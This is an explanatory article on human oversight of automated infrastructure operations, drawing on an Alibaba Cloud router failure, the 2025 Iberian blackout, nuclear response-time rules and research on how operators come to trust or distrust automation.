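# Human oversight of autonomous systems: speed of automated action and operator trust

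## Automated operations and the people who oversee them

Human oversight of autonomous systems means the arrangements by which people approve, supervise, limit or stop machines that can act without waiting for them. The subject has become pressing in infrastructure, where software already does much of the routine work of running telecom networks, power grids and data centers. The software monitors thousands of devices, and it handles many faults through closed-loop automation, in which it detects a condition, decides on a response and carries it out without waiting for a person. Companies buy this automation largely for its speed. Having a person check each action loses some of that speed, yet the people who run networks and grids often insist on checking. Whether they are right depends on how fast problems spread, how often the software errs, and how much harm an error does.

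### One failing router

*Towards LLM-Based Failure Localization in Production-Scale Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes a timed log of a fault at Alibaba Cloud, the Chinese cloud-computing company. The company runs a private network between 87 data centers, with much the same equipment and failures as a telecom carrier's.

At 01:08:08 the monitoring system raised an alert for heavy packet loss (data lost in transit) in one data center. Two minutes later it reported that the link between two core routers, B2 and A1, was flapping (repeatedly going down and coming back), and it notified the engineers on call. Further alerts showed that a neighboring router, B3, was flapping too and that B2 had stopped answering test messages. The engineers first suspected a recent service update but ruled it out at 01:18. They called in colleagues, then others, and identified B2 as the cause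 at 01:26:47. They traced traffic on B2 to check that a neighbor's fault wasn't causing its problems, confirmed the diagnosis at 01:28:15, and had isolated the router by 01:30:28.

Almost 19 of the roughly 22 and a half minutes passed before anyone knew which device was at fault. Confirming the answer took a minute and a half, and acting on it took just over two minutes.

3GPP, the partnership that writes the specifications for mobile networks, divides such a sequence into four steps in *Management and orchestration; Management services for communication service assurance; Requirements* (2024): monitor, analyse, decide and execute. A draft for a newer specification, 3GPP's *Pseudo-CR on Rapporteur cleanup and corrections* (2025), describes each step. Monitoring collects and prepares data. Analysis determines what has happened, why, and what is likely to happen next. The decision step selects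 the actions, and execution turns them into commands for particular machines. The loop then repeats, and new monitoring data show whether the actions worked. In the B2 incident, the alerts were monitoring, the long search was analysis, the choice to isolate B2 was the decision, and the commands that cut it off were execution.

Most faults at Alibaba Cloud go through this loop without an engineer. Wang and colleagues report that in a typical week, predefined rules and automated fixes clear 2,377 anomalies and engineers handle the remaining 202. Routers can make some repairs even faster. *IP Fast Reroute Framework* (Shand and Bryant, 2010) describes how each router can work out in advance where to send traffic if a neighbor, or the link to it, fails. The router detects the failure within a few tens of milliseconds and switches to the stored path without first informing the rest of the network.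 Shand and Bryant expected the simplest stored paths to cover around 80% of failures and paths that reach two hops away to cover around 98%, but both figures were illustrative and vary with the network's layout. The method needs a clear sign of failure, and they warned about false signs. B2's symptoms were less clear than those of a dead link, and its neighbor shared several of them.

### Where a person can stand

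Any of the four steps can be automated while people carry out the others. Alibaba's engineers now use BiAn, a tool built on large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots), for part of the analysis. It reads the alerts, ranks the suspect devices and explains the ranking, but the engineers still make the final decision. When Wang and colleagues replayed the B2 incident, BiAn identified the right router in 28 seconds. This should be compared with the nearly 17 minutes the engineers took to identify B2 after they were called, since someone would still have had to confirm BiAn's answer and isolate the router. The replay also began with the alerts already gathered. The gain was smaller in live use, where engineers working with BiAn found the cause 20.5% faster on average and 55.2% faster in high-risk incidents.

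Telecom carriers also report locating faults faster. According to TM Forum, the industry's association, AI agents at China Mobile cut the time to locate a broken fiber from two hours to two minutes, though a crew still has to repair the cable.

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI agents in network and computing operations. It finds comparatively strong evidence for systems that read data and diagnose faults, but the evidence becomes much less complete as systems come closer to changing the network themselves.

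If the software could also isolate B2, the arrangement would depend on what happens between the decision and its execution. There are three common names for the possibilities.

- **Human-in-the-loop:** the system cannot act until a person approves. The software proposes to isolate B2 and waits. If the engineer is busy with another alarm, B2 stays in service and the packet loss goes on.
- **Human-on-the-loop:** the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it or take over. The software isolates B2 unless the engineer steps in.
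- **Human-out-of-the-loop:** the system acts with no person able to intervene in the individual action. Fast reroute works this way, because the switch is over before an engineer could read the alert.

If an engineer doesn't respond, a human-in-the-loop system does not act, while a human-on-the-loop system goes ahead. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026), a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, treats this as the crucial distinction: approval is part of the decision itself, whereas an override comes from outside it.

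The three names are familiar from the debate over weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons by whether they fire only on a human command, fire under the supervision of someone who can override them, or fire with no human input. Usage was already inconsistent, since Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out that the US government's directive on autonomous weapons used "autonomous weapon system" for both supervised and unsupervised weapons.

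Telecom standards use a different distinction, between open and closed control loops. In 3GPP's open control loop, a person intervenes in one or more of the steps, so the time to finish depends on that person's availability and reactions. In a closed control loop, nobody intervenes inside the loop, but people set its goals and boundaries from outside. If the loop cannot correct a problem within those boundaries, a person must be told and may take back the decisions. A closed loop can run with or without a supervisor watching, so a buyer cannot tell from the label "closed" alone whether anyone can stop a bad action. Sharma and Pursiainen call the setting of goals and limits human-in-command. They expect one infrastructure to use several modes at once. A power grid, for example, might balance load automatically within milliseconds but require human approval before restoring service after an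 outage. Numbered scales of autonomy divide the same range into finer levels.

### The operator and the operating company

An operator is the person who runs or supervises the system, such as the engineer on call when B2 failed. The operating company is the organization that runs the infrastructure. The telecom industry also calls the company an "operator". 3GPP writes "human operator" when it means the person, but in its 2025 draft it also writes that closed loops take control away from "operators", which could mean either the people or the companies.

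The difference matters because the engineer and the company have different things to lose. The engineer is responsible for what happens on the shift. If software isolates a healthy router at 01:20, the engineer has to notice, undo it and keep looking for the real fault, and will probably have to explain it the next day. The company bears the cost and liability when service falls below the level it promised customers. At Alibaba Cloud, finding a root cause often takes more than ten minutes, which is longer than its service agreements allow. Wang and colleagues cite a report that a major cloud outage can cost a company $1 million an hour. The company also pays the engineers who work through 202 incidents a week.

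A company can trust a system that its operators reject. In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See describe paper mills where some operators refused to use automated controllers, which undermined the controllers' potential benefits. Operators can also trust a system more than their company does. Engineers who have seen a tool get the answer right for a year may be ready to let it act, while the company's lawyers worry that one wrong action could cut off a hospital.

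Managers can also make matters worse by how they introduce a system. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley used the term "abuse" for designers automating functions, and managers installing the result, without due regard for the effect on human performance. The operator is then left with whatever tasks the system does not perform. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that handing operational decisions to autonomous systems also blurs responsibility among designers, operators and the owners of the infrastructure. A claim that "the industry" does or does not trust automation means little unless it specifies whose trust is meant.

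### Trust, reliability and reliance

Trust is the willingness to rely on a system when its failure would cause harm. This definition follows Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, who in 1995 defined trust between people as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. Lee and See report that the 1995 definition is the most widely used, but they prefer to call trust an attitude, which comes before any intention to act. Both versions require something to be at stake, so an engineer who reads BiAn's ranking but still checks every device has risked nothing and has not yet had to trust it.

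Reliability is how often a system does its job correctly under given conditions. For example, BiAn ranked the faulty device first in 95.5% of 357 past incidents. Reliance is what the operator actually lets the system do.

Trust influences how much operators rely on automation but does not determine it. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to engage it, or who find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and operators' confidence in their own skill also affect reliance. Operators may also rely on a system they distrust because other alarms are sounding or because the company has removed the manual alternative. A company that counts how often its engineers accept a tool's suggestions is therefore measuring reliance, and may learn little about trust.

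Calibrated trust matches how reliable the system is in the conditions at hand. This is difficult because reliability can vary between incidents. BiAn's accuracy, for example, falls below 90% in high-risk incidents. It also assumes that a single device is at fault and does not yet handle faults in the links between devices. An engineer who expects 95.5% accuracy in every incident will trust the tool too much in high-risk incidents, where mistakes matter most. Lee and See use "resolution" to mean how finely a person's trust follows such differences in capability.

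Parasuraman and Riley supplied the standard terms for relying on automation more than its reliability warrants (misuse) and less than it warrants (disuse). In a well-known case of misuse, the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The paper-mill operators may have relied on automation too little. Parasuraman and Riley found that false alarms commonly cause such disuse. Trust also changes with experience, and researchers have tried to model how. But since both misuse and disuse cause harm, it makes little sense to aim simply for more trust.

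### What a human check costs

A human check costs time on every action, and it pays only when it stops a bad one. Let *p* be the share of proposed actions that are wrong, *c* the share of those wrong actions that the person catches, *H* the harm a wrong action does, and *D* the cost of delaying each action. The check is worth having when

*p* × *c* × *H* > *D*.

(Good actions that the person wrongly rejects count against the check too, and the formula leaves them out.)

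In the B2 incident, confirming the diagnosis took 88 seconds. If software isolated whatever device BiAn ranked first, and BiAn was wrong 4.5% of the time, an 88-second check that caught every mistake would prevent about one wrong isolation in every 22 incidents. The check would save time on average if a wrong isolation prolonged the outage by more than roughly 33 minutes (88 seconds divided by 0.045). In high-risk incidents, where BiAn is wrong more than 10% of the time, the threshold drops below 15 minutes. If the engineer catches only half the mistakes, both thresholds double. This rough calculation combines the delay from one incident with the error rate from a test set, so it only illustrates how the quantities interact. Wang and colleagues also note that applying a remedy to the wrong device is tolerable in most cases, which weakens the argument for checking.

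The harm caused by delay also varies from problem to problem. Each problem has a time budget, the time between its first sign and the moment when action comes too late. A planned upgrade can wait an hour for approval with almost no harm. Fast reroute has a budget of well under a second, which is too short for a human check.

Speed need not reduce trust. Fast reroute is among the quickest forms of network automation, but it does only one thing, and engineers can inspect its stored paths before anything breaks. By contrast, in an early version of BiAn, Wang and colleagues let the AI agents plan their own analysis, and the agents repeated actions in loops or failed to stop. The team replaced that design with fixed roles modeled on the engineers' procedures, and had the tool explain its rankings, partly to win the engineers' trust. Engineers mostly rated the explanations "somewhat" or "very"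 helpful. These ratings measured helpfulness rather than trust, so the evidence is only suggestive, but an operator could reasonably trust a fast system with known limits more than a slow one whose workings nobody can follow.

The bounds have to cover both what a loop may change and what those changes affect. The 3GPP draft separates the two and gives the example of a loop whose adjustment to one mobile cell is expected to affect four cells but actually affects six. Fast reroute has a similar problem, since the traffic it diverts can overload the link that receives it.

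## What faster action is worth

The value of a faster action depends mainly on the time budget. Suppose an overloaded power line will fail in 20 minutes. Software that relieves it in one second and an engineer who relieves it in ten minutes both save the line, so the company gains little from the software's speed. If the budget is two seconds, only the software can save the line. Some faults also do harm for as long as they last. Router B2 at Alibaba Cloud lost customers' data until engineers isolated it, so isolating it any sooner would have helped.

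### Milliseconds, minutes and hours

Protective relays have some of the shortest time limits in any infrastructure. A relay detects a short circuit and opens circuit breakers to cut off the faulty equipment before the fault damages it or destabilizes nearby generators. NESO, which operates Britain's electricity system, gives fault clearance times of 80 milliseconds at 400 kilovolts (kV), 100 at 275 kV, and 120 at 132 kV and below.

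When generation falls short, the grid's frequency drops, and automatic load shedding equipment disconnects some customers so that demand matches the remaining power. Under grid rules, this equipment must operate within 150 milliseconds of the frequency reaching the trigger. People choose the triggers and the customers to cut off in advance. Sharma and Pursiainen accept full automation where humans are physically too slow, provided that the design and its safeguards make it safe.

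Other deadlines are minutes long, and a prepared person can meet them. An overloaded power line, for example, heats up gradually. North American grid companies observe special limits on conditions that could lead to instability or cascading outages. According to ps-wiki's *Interconnection Reliability Operating Limit*, a company may exceed such a limit for at most 30 minutes, and some limits allow less. *TOP-007-0*, an older standard from NERC, the body that sets North American grid reliability rules, treated a company as non-compliant if it did not take the corrective action it was directed to take within 30 minutes. That is long enough for an engineer to redirect power or ask a generator to change its output, if someone notices the problem early. It leaves much less time for a search like the one at Alibaba, where engineers needed almost 19 minutes to identify B2.

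When a task takes hours, waiting a few minutes for a person to decide hardly changes when it ends. Starting up a power station can take more than an hour, and so can driving to a broken cable.

### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission companies, convened a 49-member panel under European grid rules to investigate. The panel's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) attributes the blackout to several interacting weaknesses, most of them related to voltage, rather than to a single root cause.

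Voltage depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth between pieces of equipment without delivering energy. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. Many Spanish solar and wind plants were absorbing it that day, in proportion to the power they produced. Each time one disconnected, it stopped absorbing reactive power and the voltage rose. The higher voltage triggered the protection at other plants, and they disconnected too.

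The times below come from the panel's slides and from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarizes the full report.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage begins to rise at many points on the grid |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 megawatts (MW) of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz producing 727 MW disconnect |
| 12:33:17 | Plants producing another 928 MW start to disconnect across several provinces |
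| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of the European grid |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects and the system collapses |

The collapse came 84 seconds after the voltage began to rise and 27 seconds after the first large disconnection. For comparison, the engineers at Alibaba took 88 seconds just to confirm their diagnosis.

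Spain had shunt reactors that could have lowered the voltage. These large coils absorb reactive power, and operators switched them on and off by hand. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use. The panel concluded that manual switching was too slow to connect the rest in time. Operators had disconnected some of the reactors minutes earlier, when the voltage was too low.

That earlier episode makes it harder to say how long the operators had to act. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) describes the half hour before the collapse from the control room's perspective. Red Eléctrica runs Spain's transmission grid, so it has an interest in where the blame falls. From 12:03, power and voltage on the grid oscillated. The control room connected more lines and cut exports to France and Portugal, which damped the oscillations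 but tended to raise the voltage. After 12:22, the operators began reconnecting reactors. They also asked a gas-fired plant in Andalusia to help control the voltage, but it needed an hour and a half to start. Even if they had asked at 12:03, the plant would not have been ready until 13:33, an hour after the blackout.

So operators had 84 seconds to act if the first sign was the final rise in voltage, and half an hour if it was the first oscillation. They did a great deal in that half hour, but they were working on a different problem. Red Eléctrica maintains that the voltage was still within its operating limits at 12:30. According to pv magazine, the panel also found that operators had no real-time view of the gap between the reactive power the system needed and what generators were supplying. With that information, they might have acted earlier, without having to respond faster than people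 can.

The panel recommended automatic control of shunt reactors, and its simulations indicated that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Red Eléctrica (2025) objects that reactors are static equipment, unsuited to replacing the continuous adjustment that certain power plants were supposed to provide. These positions are compatible, because automatic switching would have used spare capacity sooner but would not have made up for every plant that failed to respond.

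Automation in general did not save the grid that day either. A fast response to the wrong condition can spread a fault faster than anyone can correct it. Load shedding activated as designed in both countries but failed to stop the collapse. It was designed for a shortage of generation, which lowers the frequency, and disconnecting customers raises a voltage that is already high. The disconnections that drove the cascade were also automatic. Some plants had protection set to trip at a lower voltage than required, or to trip instantly when a short delay would have let a brief spike pass.

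The blackout is therefore good evidence for automating the switching of reactors as voltage changes, but much weaker evidence for removing people from the decisions made in the half hour before it. It also shows how much a few seconds can matter, since more than 50 million people lost electricity and Spain's transmission system was not fully restored until about 4:00 the next morning.

### Nuclear plants and the 30-minute rule

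Nuclear regulators have taken a different approach to slow human response. They expect designers to build plants in which nobody has to hurry.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation advises its inspectors in *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) that safety systems should start automatically if a fault needs a response in less than about 30 minutes. The systems should also have enough capacity, such as cooling water, to protect the plant for about 30 minutes without help. The safety analysis may "credit" (count on) an operator's action only after that period.

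Suppose the plant alerts the operators at minute zero. Let *P* be the time they need to detect the problem, diagnose it and plan a response, *A* the time they need to carry out the response, and *L* the latest moment at which the safety system can start and still protect the plant. ONR's test amounts to

max(30, *P*) + *A* < *L*.

A crew that needs 12 minutes to understand a fault and 5 minutes to act would probably finish by minute 17. The analysis can credit their action only at minute 35, so if the safety system must start by minute 25, the design fails the test. The designer then has to automate the action or make *L* longer. Owners of existing plants may argue for an exception, but they have to show why automation isn't reasonably practicable and why the operators would have enough time.

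The 30-minute rule rests on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an accident begins, when they are under stress and face many alarms before they understand what is happening. ONR states that the figure is not based on a systematic analysis of operators' response times. It allows shorter times for simple tasks. A crane driver who hears an alarm, for example, is already in control of the crane and only has to stop it.

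Other authorities use similar figures but measure them from different starting points. Western European regulators count from the event that starts the accident, while ONR counts from when the plant alerts the operator. The International Atomic Energy Agency suggests 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for actions out in the plant. The North American grid limit of 30 minutes is the longest that operators may take, whereas the nuclear figure is the shortest time that the plant must be able to go without operator action.

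In those first minutes, the nuclear rule still lets operators start a safety system before it starts automatically, and they may step in if it fails. But they should not be able to switch off a system that is working correctly while the signal that triggers it continues.

Grid companies can also design their grids to give machines and people more time to respond, without making either faster. Spain let its 400 kV grid run at up to 435 kV in some conditions, while the standard European range ends at 420 kV. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, which left almost no margin between the highest permitted voltage and the voltage at which they could disconnect. The panel recommended that Spain keep to the European range, which would widen that margin.

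### When approval becomes most of the delay

In infrastructure without such margins, automation usually speeds up only some steps. The following example uses invented but plausible times for a fault whose repair needs a person's approval.

| Step | Manual process (minutes) | Automated, with approval (minutes) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Detect | 2 | 0.5 |
| Diagnose | 20 | 1 |
| Approve | 10 | 10 |
| Fix | 3 | 0.5 |
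| **Total** | **35** | **12** |
| **Approval's share of the total** | **29%** | **83%** |

In the manual process, diagnosis takes the most time and human approval is a fairly minor delay. Automation removes 23 minutes from the three steps other than approval. Approval still takes ten minutes, which is now most of the remaining time. Sellers of automation therefore treat it as the bottleneck, since the process would take two minutes without it.

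The percentages are correct, but they are little help in deciding whether to drop the approval, because the check takes ten minutes in both columns. If the approver catches the same errors, the check is worth as much after automation as before. For example, if one proposed action in 20 is wrong, each wrong action would prolong the outage by 200 minutes, and the approver catches every mistake, the check saves as much time as it takes, on average. This is true whether the whole process takes 35 minutes or 12. The software may make errors more or less often than the engineers did, which could change the result.

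The value of removing the approval also depends on the time budget. With an hour, even the manual process finishes in time. With 20 minutes, automating the other steps is enough and the approval can stay. The sellers have a five-minute budget in mind, because the approval alone would then make the response late. With one minute, even the fully automated process is too slow, and the company needs something simpler and faster, like a relay.

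When harm builds up by the minute, a ten-minute approval costs money even if it fits within the budget. In a cloud outage that costs $1 million an hour, it costs about $167,000. That is a strong reason to make approval faster, but not necessarily to abolish it. Much of the ten minutes may be spent in a queue before anyone looks at the proposal. If an engineer could approve in a minute and a half, about as long as the confirmation of B2 took, the automated process would finish in three and a half minutes, and approval would take up 43% of that time.

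### Gains that telecom companies report

The best-known figures for real networks come from China Mobile. Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* quotes them from a March 2026 report by TM Forum. China Mobile's network operations centers reached Level 4, the second-highest level on TM Forum's scale of autonomy. The company credits this with cutting its average time to repair faults and resolve customer complaints by 30%, and the staff effort needed for back-end operations and maintenance by more than 30%.

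China Mobile produced these figures itself, and TM Forum, which promotes autonomous networks, published them. The quoted passage gives no starting date, no repair times in minutes or hours, and no figure for money saved. A 30% cut in repair time could mean going from ten hours to seven or from ten minutes to seven, which would make very different differences to a customer. Fierce Network describes steep cuts in maintenance costs, but its figure is for the reduction in staff effort and leaves out what the automation cost to buy and run.

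Average repair times are also hard to interpret. If software clears the easy faults before anyone opens a repair ticket, only the difficult ones get tickets, and the average can rise while the service improves. The average can also fall sharply if the software's quick repairs count as tickets, even though the worst outages last as long as ever. A buyer would want to know how repair times changed for the same kind of fault, especially for faults with short time budgets.

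Other results vary widely. Telkomsel reported a 6% improvement in average repair time and a 12.6% reduction in lost wireless traffic in a trial of AI-driven predictive operations in eastern Indonesia. Some carriers estimate that with enough automation they can resolve 95% of trouble tickets without a person. That is plausible for routine faults, since automation at Alibaba Cloud already clears about 92% of anomalies in a typical week, but the 5% of tickets that still need a person may include the most damaging faults.

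Bain & Company and TM Forum surveyed telecom technology chiefs and found that most were aiming to save around 30% of operating expenses by 2028. This is a target rather than a measured saving, though people sometimes quote it alongside China Mobile's 30%.

The TM Forum report lists cost-cutting as a primary motive for automation, with faster detection and repair of faults as the next priority. Much of what companies hope to gain is therefore saved labor, which doesn't require faster repairs. They can also gain from the number of actions a system can take. T-Mobile's chief technology officer, John Saw, said that its network made around 30,000 antenna adjustments during a severe winter storm in January 2026, to keep as many customers connected as possible. A control room could not practically have approved them one by one, since even at one minute each, the approvals would have taken 500 hours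 of work. Saw's account doesn't show how many customers stayed connected because of the adjustments.

### When a crew has to travel

China Mobile reportedly cut the time it takes to find a broken fiber from two hours to two minutes. If a crew then needs four hours to reach the break and splice the cable, the outage shrinks from six hours to four hours and two minutes. The 98% cut in search time therefore shortens the outage by 33%, which is still a large gain. If a supervisor spends ten minutes checking the location before the crew leaves, the check adds only about 4% to the outage and could prevent a wasted trip.

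ONR applies the same reasoning inside nuclear plants. When the control room sends someone to operate equipment by hand, the analysis has to include the time for the whole sequence, including communication and travel. ONR warns that even the assumed 60 minutes may be too short.

Restoring power after the Iberian blackout was also slow, mostly for physical reasons. Some power plants that were supposed to restart without outside electricity had trouble doing so. Small restored sections of the grid became unstable, partly because nobody could control the renewable generation connected to them. Several attempts to rebuild regional grids from within failed. Voice communication broke down at generators and local distribution companies, though it kept working at the transmission companies. Better software might have helped coordinate the work, but making each decision a few minutes faster would have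 done little to get a failed station running. The panel recommended realistic restart tests at least every three years and telephone links that keep working for at least 24 hours without the public network.

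## How operators come to trust or distrust automation

Automatic switching could have connected Spain's spare reactors within seconds, but only if the control room had left it on. Operators often choose whether to use automation and how closely to watch it, and their trust influences both choices. An operator observes what the system does, comes to trust it more or less, and relies on it accordingly. That reliance then affects what the operator observes next.

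### What operators have to go on

Lee and See sort the evidence behind trust into three kinds, which they call performance, process and purpose.

Performance is what the automation has done so far. For BiAn, Alibaba's diagnostic tool, this includes how often it ranked the faulty device first in past incidents. Process is how the automation works. With fast reroute, engineers can see in advance where traffic will go if a link fails. Purpose is what the designers meant the automation to do. Automatic load shedding is meant for shortages of generation, so an operator who remembers this has reason to doubt that it can stop a collapse involving high voltage, such as Spain's, even if its record is good.

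Trust is more stable when more than one kind of evidence supports it. An engineer who knows only that a tool has been right for a year can't tell whether a strange answer is a mistake or the correct answer to a strange fault. A new system has no track record, so operators may first base their trust on its stated purpose and learn about its performance later. They also listen to colleagues. Lee and See describe an experiment in which false alarms slowed people's responses to warnings, but gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted the delay.

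Operators can judge some kinds of automation without relying on them. An engineer can compare a diagnostic tool's answers with her own for months before acting on one. But she can't see how well an automatic pump controller works while she is running the pump by hand. Lee and See suggest this is one reason trust may not recover fully after a faulty controller improves.

### The pasteurization plant experiments

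John Lee, the co-author of that review, and Neville Moray measured the loop in the early 1990s. Lee's doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), describes four experiments with a simulated pasteurization plant that had three automatic controllers. Participants chose between automatic and manual control of parts of the plant. Some faults were brief and others continued. Participants also rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in their own manual control. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* (Kelly, Boardman and colleagues, 2003), a review for the European air traffic agency EUROCONTROL, reports that they gave these ratings after each trial, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely").

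Lee and Moray fitted an equation to the trust ratings. In simplified form it is

*T*(*t*) = *a* × *T*(*t* − 1) + *b* × *P*(*t*) − *c* × *F*(*t*).

*T*(*t*) is trust after trial *t*, *P*(*t*) is how well the plant performed in that trial, and *F*(*t*) is the size of any fault. The weights *a*, *b* and *c* are positive, and *a* is less than 1, so the influence of older experiences fades.

Suppose, for illustration, that *a* is 0.6 and a fault lowers trust by 2 points in the trial where it occurs. If the fault then disappears and performance stays the same, trust is still 1.2 points lower after the next trial, 0.7 points lower one trial later, and close to normal after five or six. If the fault continues, the loss grows from 2 points to 3.2, then 3.9, and levels off at 5. Lee and See report that, in practice, trust stops falling once operators understand a continuing fault and learn to work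 around it. The equation can partly account for this, because working around a fault raises *P*.

Participants' use of the automatic controllers depended on the difference between their trust in the controllers and their self-confidence, *T* − *S*, rather than on trust alone. For example, a newcomer who rates a tool 5 out of 10 and himself 3 is more likely to use it than a senior engineer who rates the tool 7 and herself 9, even though he trusts it less. A company that wants to know why its engineers avoid a tool therefore has to ask about their confidence in manual work as well as their trust in the tool.

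A model based on participants' trust, self-confidence and general leaning for or against automation accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in their use of the three controllers. In the third experiment, Lee found that the model still worked with different faults. The fit is close for a psychological model, but it comes from one simulated plant and can't prove that the ratings caused the choices. In the fourth experiment, participants checked the automation more often when they distrusted it, so distrust takes up attention even when the operator leaves the automation running.

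Kelly and colleagues describe a drawback of mistrust in a European simulation of future air traffic control. Planning software sometimes proposed that one aircraft climb safely in front of another. The controllers responsible for the aircraft did not trust such plans and watched them closely. The software was supposed to let each controller handle more traffic, and the researchers cited mistrust as one reason the trial did not show that gain.

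Small differences in operators' initial trust can grow because relying on automation affects what they observe. Lee and See describe how an operator with slightly more trust might switch the automation on, see it work and come to trust it more, while one with slightly less might stay with manual control and never get that evidence. One could end up using fully automatic control and the other fully manual control of the same equipment.

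### Which errors do the most damage

Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable effects reduced trust more than a large but constant one, and that people will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand. An engineer can easily correct an electricity demand forecast that is always 5% too low, but can't correct one that is sometimes 3% too low and sometimes 3% too high without knowing which to expect.

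The timing of errors also affects trust. When automation started out unreliable and later improved, people trusted and used it less than its later reliability warranted. Trust stayed higher when automation started out reliable and then got worse. If a company installs a tool before it works well, operators may therefore trust and use it too little long after the company has fixed the early errors.

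Distrust can also spread to parts of a system that work. Kelly and colleagues describe an experiment in which Muir and Moray gave a pump a poor display. Participants came to distrust the pump's control system as well, although it was working properly. Their distrust did not extend to similar but independent equipment. Similarly, network engineers who find an error in a tool's fault reports could start to doubt its repairs too, without losing trust in a separate tool.

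Some errors don't reduce trust when they should. In another study that Kelly and colleagues review, medical staff doubted a diagnostic system only when its errors were large, possibly because they deferred to it as an expert. Small errors could then accumulate without anyone correcting them.

### False alarms and misses

Monitoring software can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a real problem. Researchers distinguish operators' "compliance", which means acting when the alarm sounds, from their "reliance", which in this narrower sense means turning to other work while it is silent. In principle, false alarms should weaken only compliance, because they make alarms less informative, and misses should weaken only reliance.

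*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target centered while watching a hard-to-read gauge, and pressed a key when the gauge left its safe range. These failures occurred in 40 of the 80 trials. Some students had no aid, and others had one that was always right. Two further groups had aids that were right in only 48 trials. One aid caught all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms. The other gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures. Both groups knew which kind of error to expect.

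As expected, students whose aid was prone to misses complied with every correct alarm but spent more effort checking the gauge when the aid was silent. False alarms damaged both responses. Students whose aid was prone to false alarms agreed with only 35% of them, which was sensible, but they also steered worse while the aid was silent than students with the perfect aid did. Their aid's silence was completely reliable, so they could have ignored the gauge until an alarm sounded, but they apparently kept checking it.

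The false alarms also made students worse at detecting failures. Students without an aid scored 3.03 on *d′*, a measure of how well people tell real failures from normal readings. Those whose aid missed failures scored 2.61, which was not significantly different. Those whose aid gave false alarms scored 2.04 and would have done better with it switched off.

False alarms do not damage trust more than misses in every setting. In a small air traffic simulation that Kelly and colleagues describe, an aid that failed to warn of an approaching conflict lost more trust than one that gave a false alarm. The researchers attributed the difference to the more serious consequences of a miss. In infrastructure, though, false alarms can outnumber real ones because faults are rare. Suppose software checks 10,000 devices, of which 10 are faulty, and flags every faulty device and 1% of the healthy ones. About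 100 of its 110 alarms will be false. The software classifies about 99% of devices correctly, but an engineer who responds to an alarm will find nothing wrong about nine times out of ten.

### The reliability below which an aid does harm

In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon estimated how reliable an aid must be to help at all. *Separation Management*, a 2012 report by Rein, Masalonis and colleagues for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes their method. Wickens and Dixon collected 35 comparisons, from 16 studies, between people working with an imperfect aid and those working without one. They scored each comparison by whether the aid made performance significantly better or worse, then fitted a line relating the scores to the share of cases the aid got right. The line crossed from harm to benefit at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

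Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with stricter rules for including studies, and measured how much each aid helped or hurt. Their 34 comparisons from 12 studies gave a reliability threshold of 65%, close to the first estimate, but with a confidence interval from 39% to 72%. Reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in how much the aids helped.

The evidence of harm is even weaker. Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid made performance worse, and both came from one research group using very similar tasks. Without them, Rein and colleagues could not have calculated a threshold. Their estimate supports a warning that a poor aid can do harm, but not a rule that any aid above 70% will help.

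A single percentage also depends on what one counts. The FAA wanted to judge a tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft up to 20 minutes ahead. The tool passed the threshold when Rein and colleagues gave it credit for every pair of aircraft it correctly did not flag, but failed when they left those pairs out. The network software in the example above has the same ambiguity, since it classifies 99% of devices correctly but only 9% of its alarms are real. Rein and colleagues tried using the share of alarms that are real as the measure, but found no reliable relationship between that share and how much an aid helped.

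The reliability level at which trust drops sharply varies even more between studies. Lee and See found estimates of 60%, 70% and 90%, and concluded that no single level leads to distrust.

### Algorithm aversion

People sometimes reject an algorithm even after watching it outperform a person. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, had participants choose whether their payment would depend on an algorithm's forecasts or a human's. Participants who had first seen the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. The researchers found that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake.

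In these experiments the algorithm was the better forecaster, so rejecting it cost participants money. An operator who sees a tool fail rarely knows that it is better overall. A strange mistake may reveal a condition that the tool can't handle, and the operator is then right to trust it less in that condition. Aversion becomes a problem when one error leads the operator to reject the tool in all conditions.

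Giving people some control over an algorithm can reduce their aversion to it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016; published in a journal in 2018) reports that participants choosing between their own forecasts and an algorithm's were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. A grid company might apply this by letting operators adjust an automatic voltage target within a range narrow enough that a bad adjustment would do little harm. The method does not help when operators have only a few seconds to act.

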